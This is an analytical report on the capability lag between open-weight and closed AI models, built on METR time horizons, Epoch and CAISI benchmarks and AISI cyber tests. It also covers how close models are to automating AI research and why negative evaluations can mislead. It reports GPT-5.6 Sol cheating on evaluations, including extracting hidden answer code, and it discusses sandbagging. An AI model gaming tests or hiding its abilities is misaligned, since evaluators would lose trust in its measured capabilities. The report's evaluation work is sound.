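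Both lags were longer at the end of 2025 than at the start. That could mean the open models were falling further behind, but five models are too few to be sure, and each horizon is uncertain. The ratio of the leading closed model's horizon to the open model's, measured at each open model's release, shows no clear trend. It was 2.2 for DeepSeek's V3, 1.5 for R1, 2.9 for R1-0528, 2.4 for gpt-oss-120b (3.1 once GPT-5 came out two days later) and 2.4 for Kimi.

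R1-0528 and Kimi were further behind the closed models at an 80% success rate than at 50%. At 80%, R1-0528's horizon was 4 minutes, shorter than the 5 minutes o1-preview had reached 8.5 months earlier, and Kimi's was 12 minutes, shorter than the 15 minutes Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 8.4 months earlier. Measured the same way at 50%, their lags were 5.3 and 6.7 months. The 80% horizons are rounded to the minute, and faults at Kimi's host may have shortened its horizon. gpt-oss-120b was no further behind at 80% than at 50%.

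All of these lags are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the weaker side will take to reach the leader's current level. That gap has to be forecast, and it can be longer. In METR's tests, no open model had reached o3's 94-minute time horizon by the time Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, almost seven months after o3's release.

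### Counting the gap in doublings

Another way to estimate the lag is to ask how many times an open model's horizon would have to double to equal the leader's, and how long closed models take to double theirs:

lag = log₂(h_closed / h_open) × doubling time

GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes and gpt-oss-120b's was 45 minutes. The ratio is 3.07, or 1.62 doublings. The gap in months depends on which of METR's trends one uses.

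| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Lag of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025, Time Horizon 1.0 | 11 months |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.0 | 9 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 7 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 months |

The release dates make seven months the best estimate, while eleven months relies on the slower progress of earlier years. The closed models' time horizon rose from 41 minutes with o1 to 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it rose steadily in between, it passed 45 minutes in early January 2025. GPT-5 came out seven months later, so the closed models' horizon doubled about every 131 days over this period. This exactly matches the Time Horizon 1.1 trend, but the match is partly luck, because the horizons here come from the older suite.

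For Kimi K2 Thinking, the formula needs an adjustment because GPT-5 was already three months old when Kimi was released. GPT-5 was 2.4 times ahead, or 1.25 doublings, which is 5.4 months at 131 days each. Adding the three months gives a lag of 8.4 months, the same as in the first table. Thirteen days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes. Using that model as the leader gives a lag of 6.8 months. The estimate fell because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the trend, not because Kimi had caught up. Any method that relies on one leading model is affected by how far that model is above or below the trend. Matching release dates avoids this problem.

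### Whether running an open model twice closes the gap

A lag of several months would matter less if users could make up for it by running a cheap open model more than once. louismegatron argued this for R1-0528, as described in the section on DeepSeek, and also for Kimi K2 Thinking, comparing Kimi with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 18 days after Kimi. Two runs appeared to be enough in every comparison except Kimi against Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

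According to METR's fitted curves, Kimi has about a 28% chance of completing a task of 173 minutes, the horizon at which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time. Two independent runs would give Kimi a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, nearly matching one run of the closed model. At Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes, Kimi's chance is about 20% per run, so it would need four runs to reach 50%.

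As with R1-0528, this assumes that the runs are independent, but a second run helps only on tasks that a model sometimes completes. METR's results for GPT-5 give an idea of how much that matters, as they were mixed on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each mixed task and a single run succeeded on 50% of all the tasks, a second run would succeed on half of the mixed tasks that the first run failed and on none of the other failures. That would raise the total to 58%, and further runs couldn't raise it above about 67%. With full independence, the second run alone would raise it to 75%.

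A commenter on louismegatron's post raised this problem, and added that independence would also make the closed models look much stronger, since their users can run them twice too. louismegatron then checked METR's results for individual tasks and conceded that the method was flawed. Kimi almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still completed some of them.

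louismegatron still thought that repeated runs would help on tasks that both models can complete. That seems right, and it means that an open model can make up for some of its unreliability. It can't make up for the difference in the longest tasks it can do at all, and the lag in the 50% horizon is largely about those.

### Other measures of the lag in 2026

Between adding Kimi K2 Thinking to its tracker and September 2026, METR added eight closed models and no open-weight ones. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess autonomy risks. The recent models it names as still lacking a time horizon are all closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5). METR has no time horizon for DeepSeek V4, the GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Z.ai or Kimi K3, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere.

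The nearest substitute is a study that applied the time-horizon method to hacking. According to *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, the study combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks. Ten security professionals helped calibrate how long the new tasks take humans. The best closed models had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours. GLM-5, from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind.

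The most widely used general estimate is shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

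The "not significantly better" test favors the open model. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average score difference of eight points also suggests a lag of more than four months, because OpenAI's models gained about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

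Epoch starts counting from the day a closed model moves ahead, as the last column of the first table does. The last three open models in that column were 5.3 to 6.7 months behind on METR's tasks. Applying the stricter rule to Epoch's scores for the same models gives 5.3 months for R1-0528, 7.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 6.7 for Kimi K2 Thinking. So METR's tasks and Epoch's index give mostly similar lags for these models, and much of the apparent disagreement between "four months" and "six to eight" comes from how each method treats a tie.

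The estimated gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
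|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (public mathematics problems) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the closed models on the public tests and far behind on the private ones. This could be because developers tune their models to well-known tests, or because the public tests are easier and leave less room for a gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, also finds that public benchmarks underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. According to the post, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosts, as METR does, and those hosts can have faults. CAISI avoided this problem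 by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The same pattern appears with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it 3.4 months behind the closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4. Z.ai claimed that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

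### The lag on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only on cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for 2026, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the 2026 range come from different kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding one flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which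 was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even when Anthropic released it.

This is probably the best clue to what METR would find, since METR's time horizon depends on how well a model copes with longer tasks. But it is a weak clue, because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. And it did little to tune the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they were.

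AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and described the gap as narrowing. Epoch AI's general estimates rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. These changes are small compared with the differences between methods, so it isn't clear that the general gap has moved much. Even on hacking, the gap has not obviously kept shrinking since the summer. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind.

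### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days the gap seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old.

Kimi K3's estimated lag depended on the test. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated from early results, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Extending the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that they would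 match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, eleven months after its release.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own commands on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, another hacking test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models.

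Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of theirs. Here louismegatron's argument has some force. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, seven attempts would give it about a 52% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders, who might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

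METR horizons are missing for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and can only be estimated from closed models of similar strength. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2. If so, their horizons on Time Horizon 1.1 would be about three and a half hours and about six hours. Such estimates can be wrong, because models with similar scores can have different horizons. Kimi K2 Thinking has almost the same ECI score as o4-mini, but its horizon was 58 minutes and o4-mini's was 79. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also did badly on PortBench, the CAISI test most like METR's longer tasks, so their real horizons are probably shorter than these estimates.

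## How near the open models were to automating AI research

A lag of several months behind the closed models matters more if those models are close to automating AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR each define that danger differently.

### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR draw the line

| Threshold | What a model or company must do to cross it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
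| OpenAI, Critical | Automate AI research fully, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement (such as o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic, early warning | Use AI-assisted research to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| METR, level of concern | Make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise cause a rapid intelligence explosion |

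OpenAI sets its two levels in its Preparedness Framework, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's. METR states its own in the report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The numbers in these definitions are not on one scale. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fifth describe how fast models improve, while METR's tenfold describes how fast researchers work. Researchers who work ten times as fast may still have to wait for the same training runs. Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

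S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If AI does half of the work twelve times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, S would only reach 2. For S to reach 10, AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work.

METR thinks that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes people more than 10% of the time they would need to write it themselves. People who have to do this can't work ten times as fast. METR therefore expects a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering, with very little human oversight.

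### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR asked what OpenAI might build in the six months after November 2025, because a company can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. In its earlier report on GPT-5, METR considered only improvements up to the size of the step from o3 to GPT-5. It switched to a fixed period because limiting the size of the improvement in advance partly assumes the answer.

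In the report, the new model's time horizon was about 162 minutes, with a confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR's tracker lists 173 minutes. The report's estimate was on trend, falling between what a seven-month and a four-month doubling time would predict. OpenAI told METR that the result was consistent with the growth in its training compute.

To project the trend forward, METR then resampled its data many times and, for each sample, estimated how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing and how long the new model's horizon was. It counted growth from 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours,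 and said confidential information from OpenAI supported this limit.

A 20-hour time horizon is below what METR considers necessary for catastrophic risk through AI research automation or rogue replication, though METR doesn't say what horizon would be enough. A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail more than half the time at longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it or making a language-model service that survives hardware failures. METR would expect the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time to be about a quarter as long, so the model would also fail more than one in five tasks that take a person a day.

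METR gave models two tasks of more than 20 hours, building a program that tells users when and where to go stargazing and building a text-based adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, although one of its stargazing attempts got notably further. METR also points to agents that solved many hour-long coding tasks in its tests but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

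The forecast held up fairly well. METR later measured the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, at about six and a half hours, half the forecast's worst case. METR made that measurement with Time Horizon 1.1, which tends to give strong models longer horizons than the suite it used for the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the same month, close to the April limit, but it is an Anthropic model and the forecast covered only OpenAI's.

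The argument depends on the trend continuing. METR couldn't rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### Counting the doublings for the open models

METR did not apply this argument to gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2 Thinking, so extending it to them is an inference. On Time Horizon 1.0, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 3.8 times gpt-oss-120b's and three times Kimi's. If METR was right that six more months of progress from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not reach the level of concern, six more months from these weaker models should not either.

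METR's worst case was about five times the new model's time horizon. The same growth would take gpt-oss-120b from 45 minutes to 3.7 hours and Kimi from 58 minutes to 4.8 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out between five and six months after Kimi, gives a rough check. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2.3 hours on the same suite, less than half of Kimi's 4.8-hour worst case.

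A model needs log₂(target / horizon) more doublings of its time horizon to reach a target. METR considers 20 hours too low to be a danger level, so that target gives only the minimum distance to one. The 40-hour and 167-hour rows below are illustrations, equal to one working week and roughly one working month. METR has not endorsed either as a threshold.

| Target horizon | Doublings from gpt-oss-120b (45 min) | Doublings from Kimi K2 Thinking (58 min) |
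|---|---|---|
| 13 h 25 min (METR's worst case for OpenAI by April 2026) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 20 hours (still too low, according to METR) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 40 hours (illustration) | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 167 hours (illustration) | 7.8 | 7.4 |

If time horizons double every 131 days, open models would reach 20 hours in April 2027 starting from gpt-oss-120b's level in August 2025, or in June 2027 starting from Kimi's level in November 2025. The date is very sensitive to the doubling time. From either starting point, it would fall in the last quarter of 2026 if the doubling time is 89 days, and in the spring of 2028 if it is seven months.

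GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, suggests that the middle estimate is about right. Its estimated horizon is six hours on Time Horizon 1.1, or about 3.9 hours on the old scale if the new suite lengthened its horizon by 55 percent, as it did GPT-5's. That would put GLM-5.2 2.4 doublings beyond gpt-oss-120b after ten months, or about one doubling every four months, and it would take another 2.4 doublings to reach 20 hours. This estimate relies on another estimate and is probably generous.

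gpt-oss-120b looks further away when judged by its 80% horizon. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. gpt-oss-120b's 80% horizon of 7 minutes would have to double 5.4 times to reach that, and Kimi's of 12 minutes would have to double 4.6 times. The 80% horizon may be the better guide, since METR's case against a tenfold speed-up is largely about how much checking people have to do.

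METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), published two weeks after gpt-oss-120b's release, projected that if trends held, agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. The table is compatible with this. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work, which is 9.4 doublings from gpt-oss-120b's time horizon. That would take five and a half years at seven months per doubling, or a little over three years at 131 days.

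### From test tasks to research

These counts are based on treating research as a longer version of the tasks in METR's suite, but research also involves work that the suite leaves out. In a RE-Bench problem, somebody has already chosen the question, written a working solution to improve on and supplied a program that scores the result. A researcher has to decide which question is worth months of effort, and often doesn't know for weeks whether the answer was any good. Some ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes far more computing than an eight-hour exercise allows. Even on RE-Bench's narrower problems, R1 reached only the 28th percentile of experts, and METR has published no separate RE-Bench score for gpt-oss-120b or Kimi.

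A model's failure on such tasks also doesn't show how much it can help a person. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* raises this objection to extrapolating time horizons to forecast AI research. A laboratory can go faster by speeding up parts of the research process, which is easier than automating all of it. Tests of whether a model can do research independently would then miss most of the speed-up.

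The objection is good, because the speed-up METR later found at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. It proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of labour, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Those measures require a company's records, not just a copy of the weights.

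The best evidence on how much models of this strength help human engineers is METR's early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. AI tools with horizons of about an hour gave them little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks. Kimi's horizon was 58 minutes, so a reasonable first guess is that it would give similar results, at least for experts working on code they know well. However, the participants were not AI researchers, and tools for using agents have improved since.

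METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools and no longer trusts the method. Some developers declined to take part, or held back work they expected AI to speed up, so METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested. It is also hard to time a single task when developers run several agents at once. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026. The median worker reported that the value of their work had risen 1.4 to 2 times, which is far below ten times, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was even that large.

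### Where the closed models stood in 2026

The closed models have come much closer to the thresholds since METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking, but no evaluator has reported fully automated AI research.

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR could no longer rely on the time horizon for this judgment because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model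 was not far beyond the best existing ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a smaller milestone in *Research acceleration*. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, that is 24 hours, or five doublings from gpt-oss-120b's 45 minutes. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company calls its progress strong.

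Anthropic published an automation index in the same month. By its estimate, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any error in how they judge their own contribution would carry into the index. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead research at the company by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. His projection extends a few months of growth through the part of research that has been hardest to automate, so it is better read as a sign of how fast the index rose than as a forecast of dates.

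### Whether the pace of progress has doubled

Anthropic's position on its own threshold changed over the autumn. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not doubled the pace. In the private version of its risk report, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,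 research group says* reports that METR also said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR (2026) had raised a related problem months earlier, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also found that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

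METR's own investigation found this kind of partial speed-up. It compared how fast benchmark scores for Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth was 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

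METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started scaling up its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a larger part at the end of 2025.

Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model reported far larger effects. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5. Read literally, this is above METR's tenfold level of concern, but METR finds such answers hard to interpret, and the pace of progress had only doubled. Both figures could be right. Under Amdahl's formula, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast doubles the overall speed, while a tenfold overall speed-up would require doing about 98% of the work 12 times as fast.

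People outside Anthropic can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

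On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

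By its own account, Anthropic reached the lowest numerical threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, about a year after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's tenfold level is still well beyond the pace measured at Anthropic.

### What the lag implies

The open models of 2025 came out five to eight months after closed models with similar time horizons. If that lag holds, open models as capable as the closed ones available in November 2026 would appear between April and July 2027.

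The open models lag further behind the models that companies use for their own research. Of the unreleased models behind Anthropic's speed-up, one finished training in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that companies often use new models for research before releasing them. If a laboratory has a model for two months before the public does, as METR assumed for OpenAI, a lag of five to eight months becomes seven to ten.

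The gap in ability also grows when the leaders speed up, even if the lag in months stays constant. If time horizons double every 131 days, a seven-month lag is 1.6 doublings, so the closed model's horizon is about three times as long. If closed models' horizons doubled twice as fast, seven months would be 3.3 doublings and the ratio would be more than nine. Open models could keep the lag from growing only by speeding up as well, which depends on whether their developers get the same help from AI. METR investigated only Anthropic, so its report can't answer that question.

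### Why the weights are not a laboratory

All four thresholds describe what AI does for an organisation that already does AI research, and someone who downloads a model does not get the rest of such an organisation with it.

The largest missing part is computing power. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would take about 30 years on an eight-chip server and about three months on a thousand chips. A developer also needs computing power for the experiments that decide how to do the training run. An agent doing the research competes for the same chips, and Kimi K2 Thinking fills an eight-card server before running any experiments. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, estimates that AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power for running their AIs as ordinary users have. The number is plainly meant loosely, but such an advantage explains how the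 same model could do much more inside a company than outside.

METR's finding that training compute had not begun to grow faster at Anthropic is consistent with this point. It means that extra growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Anthropic still had a very large supply, and METR didn't test whether Anthropic's methods would work for someone with a small one.

Know-how is missing too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that he also has a commercial reason to say so. But if he is right, a competitor would need both a capable model and knowledge of how to organise research around it to get the speed-up.

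The release of a strong open model matters most to organisations that have data centres and researchers but no comparable model, such as smaller AI companies or government programmes. For a hobbyist with one graphics card, gpt-oss-120b is just a coding assistant. Publishing Kimi's weights did not help Moonshot's own research, since it already had them, but any well-equipped rival could start using the model the same day. In 2025 that rival would have gained a model that succeeded half the time on tasks that take an engineer about an hour, and anyone could already rent better closed models.

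## How much confidence a negative finding deserves

Every judgment that the open models of 2025 were far from dangerous relies on tests the models failed. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring it out. METR worded its finding on DeepSeek-R1 with this in mind, writing that it "failed to find significant evidence" of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models rather than that R1 lacked such capabilities.

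The finding is also a comparison, so it would hold even if every existing model were dangerous. Comparing models largely cancels out errors that affect all of them on the same tasks. But most of the models METR compared with R1 were closed, and a level of ability that is acceptable in a model its developer controls may not be acceptable in one that anybody can retrain.

### What a negative result is worth

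How reassuring a negative finding is depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that the test gives a false alarm for 2% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, on average 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless, and the test clears 931 of the harmless ones.

If the test misses 30% of dangerous models, it also clears 15 of those. A cleared model then has a 15 in 946 chance of being dangerous, or 1.6%. If the test misses 90%, it clears 45 dangerous models, and the chance is 45 in 976, or 4.6%. That is hardly better than the 5% before the test. The general formula is

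P(dangerous, given a negative result) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − a))

where p is the chance before the test, m is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and a is the false-alarm rate.

Nobody has measured how often METR's tests miss a dangerous model, which would take a set of models already known to be dangerous. Repeating a test doesn't necessarily lower the miss rate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing. If it passes two tests that each miss 30% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If it passes one such test twice with the same unsuitable scaffold, the chance stays near 1.6%, where it was after the first pass. METR's five or more runs per task guard against bad luck but not against a weakness in the set-up that affects every run.

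### Why the scores may be too low

METR spent less than a week adapting its scaffold to R1, so a better scaffold might have shown more ability. METR has since measured how much the scaffold matters for two closed models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR had already measured GPT-5 with Triframe, the scaffold it also used for R1, and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

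The companies' tools did no better. When the researcher resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One reason may be that people normally use these tools interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

A scaffold that suits a model poorly can still cut its measured time horizon by more than half. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, though the tasks were not exactly the same. For R1's general tasks, METR describes only one scaffold, Triframe.

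Research outside METR has found larger effects, mostly on cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used an academic leaderboard's data on 18 models, each run in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The same switch could help one model and hurt another, so a scaffold that suits GPT-5 may not suit R1. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Claude did the data analysis under their guidance.

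*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold while keeping the same model changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points. On the curve fitted to gpt-oss-120b, raising a 50% success rate to 58% would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 1.5, from 45 minutes to 69. That error is noticeable but small compared with the gap between the model's horizon and any danger level.

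A token limit can make an inefficient agent look less capable, because the agent runs out of tokens before it finishes. METR checks for this by plotting a model's time horizon at each level of token use, counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. If the horizon is still rising at the limit, the limit was too low. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR's researcher raised the limit to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

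These results are reassuring about the token limit in general, but less so for R1, which used its 8 million tokens wastefully. METR did not report the same check for R1.

#### Retraining by other people

Nobody, including METR, has directly measured how much an open model's time horizon would grow if other people retrained it to work as an agent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and others, which found that some improvements made after a model's main training were equivalent to increasing training compute 10 to 100 times. That finding is about older models and can't be converted into a time horizon.

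The best available clues to how much an outsider could improve a model are the gains that developers made themselves. DeepSeek's updates to V3 and R1 lengthened their time horizons by 26 and 20 percent within a few months. Reasoning brought a larger gain at OpenAI, where o1-preview's time horizon was 2.4 times GPT-4o's, although the two models may differ in other ways. An outsider with R1's weights in early 2025 might have achieved a gain larger than DeepSeek's but smaller than OpenAI's. There was probably less room to improve gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which were already trained to use tools.

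A later technique could matter more than any of these. Before o1-preview came out, few people outside the leading companies expected reasoning to help so much, and a tester in mid-2024 would have had no good way to account for it.

#### Sandbagging

The errors described so far are accidental, but a model could also fail on purpose. METR said it had not tried to verify whether R1 was misrepresenting its abilities, and that its tests "aren't robust to intentional sandbagging".

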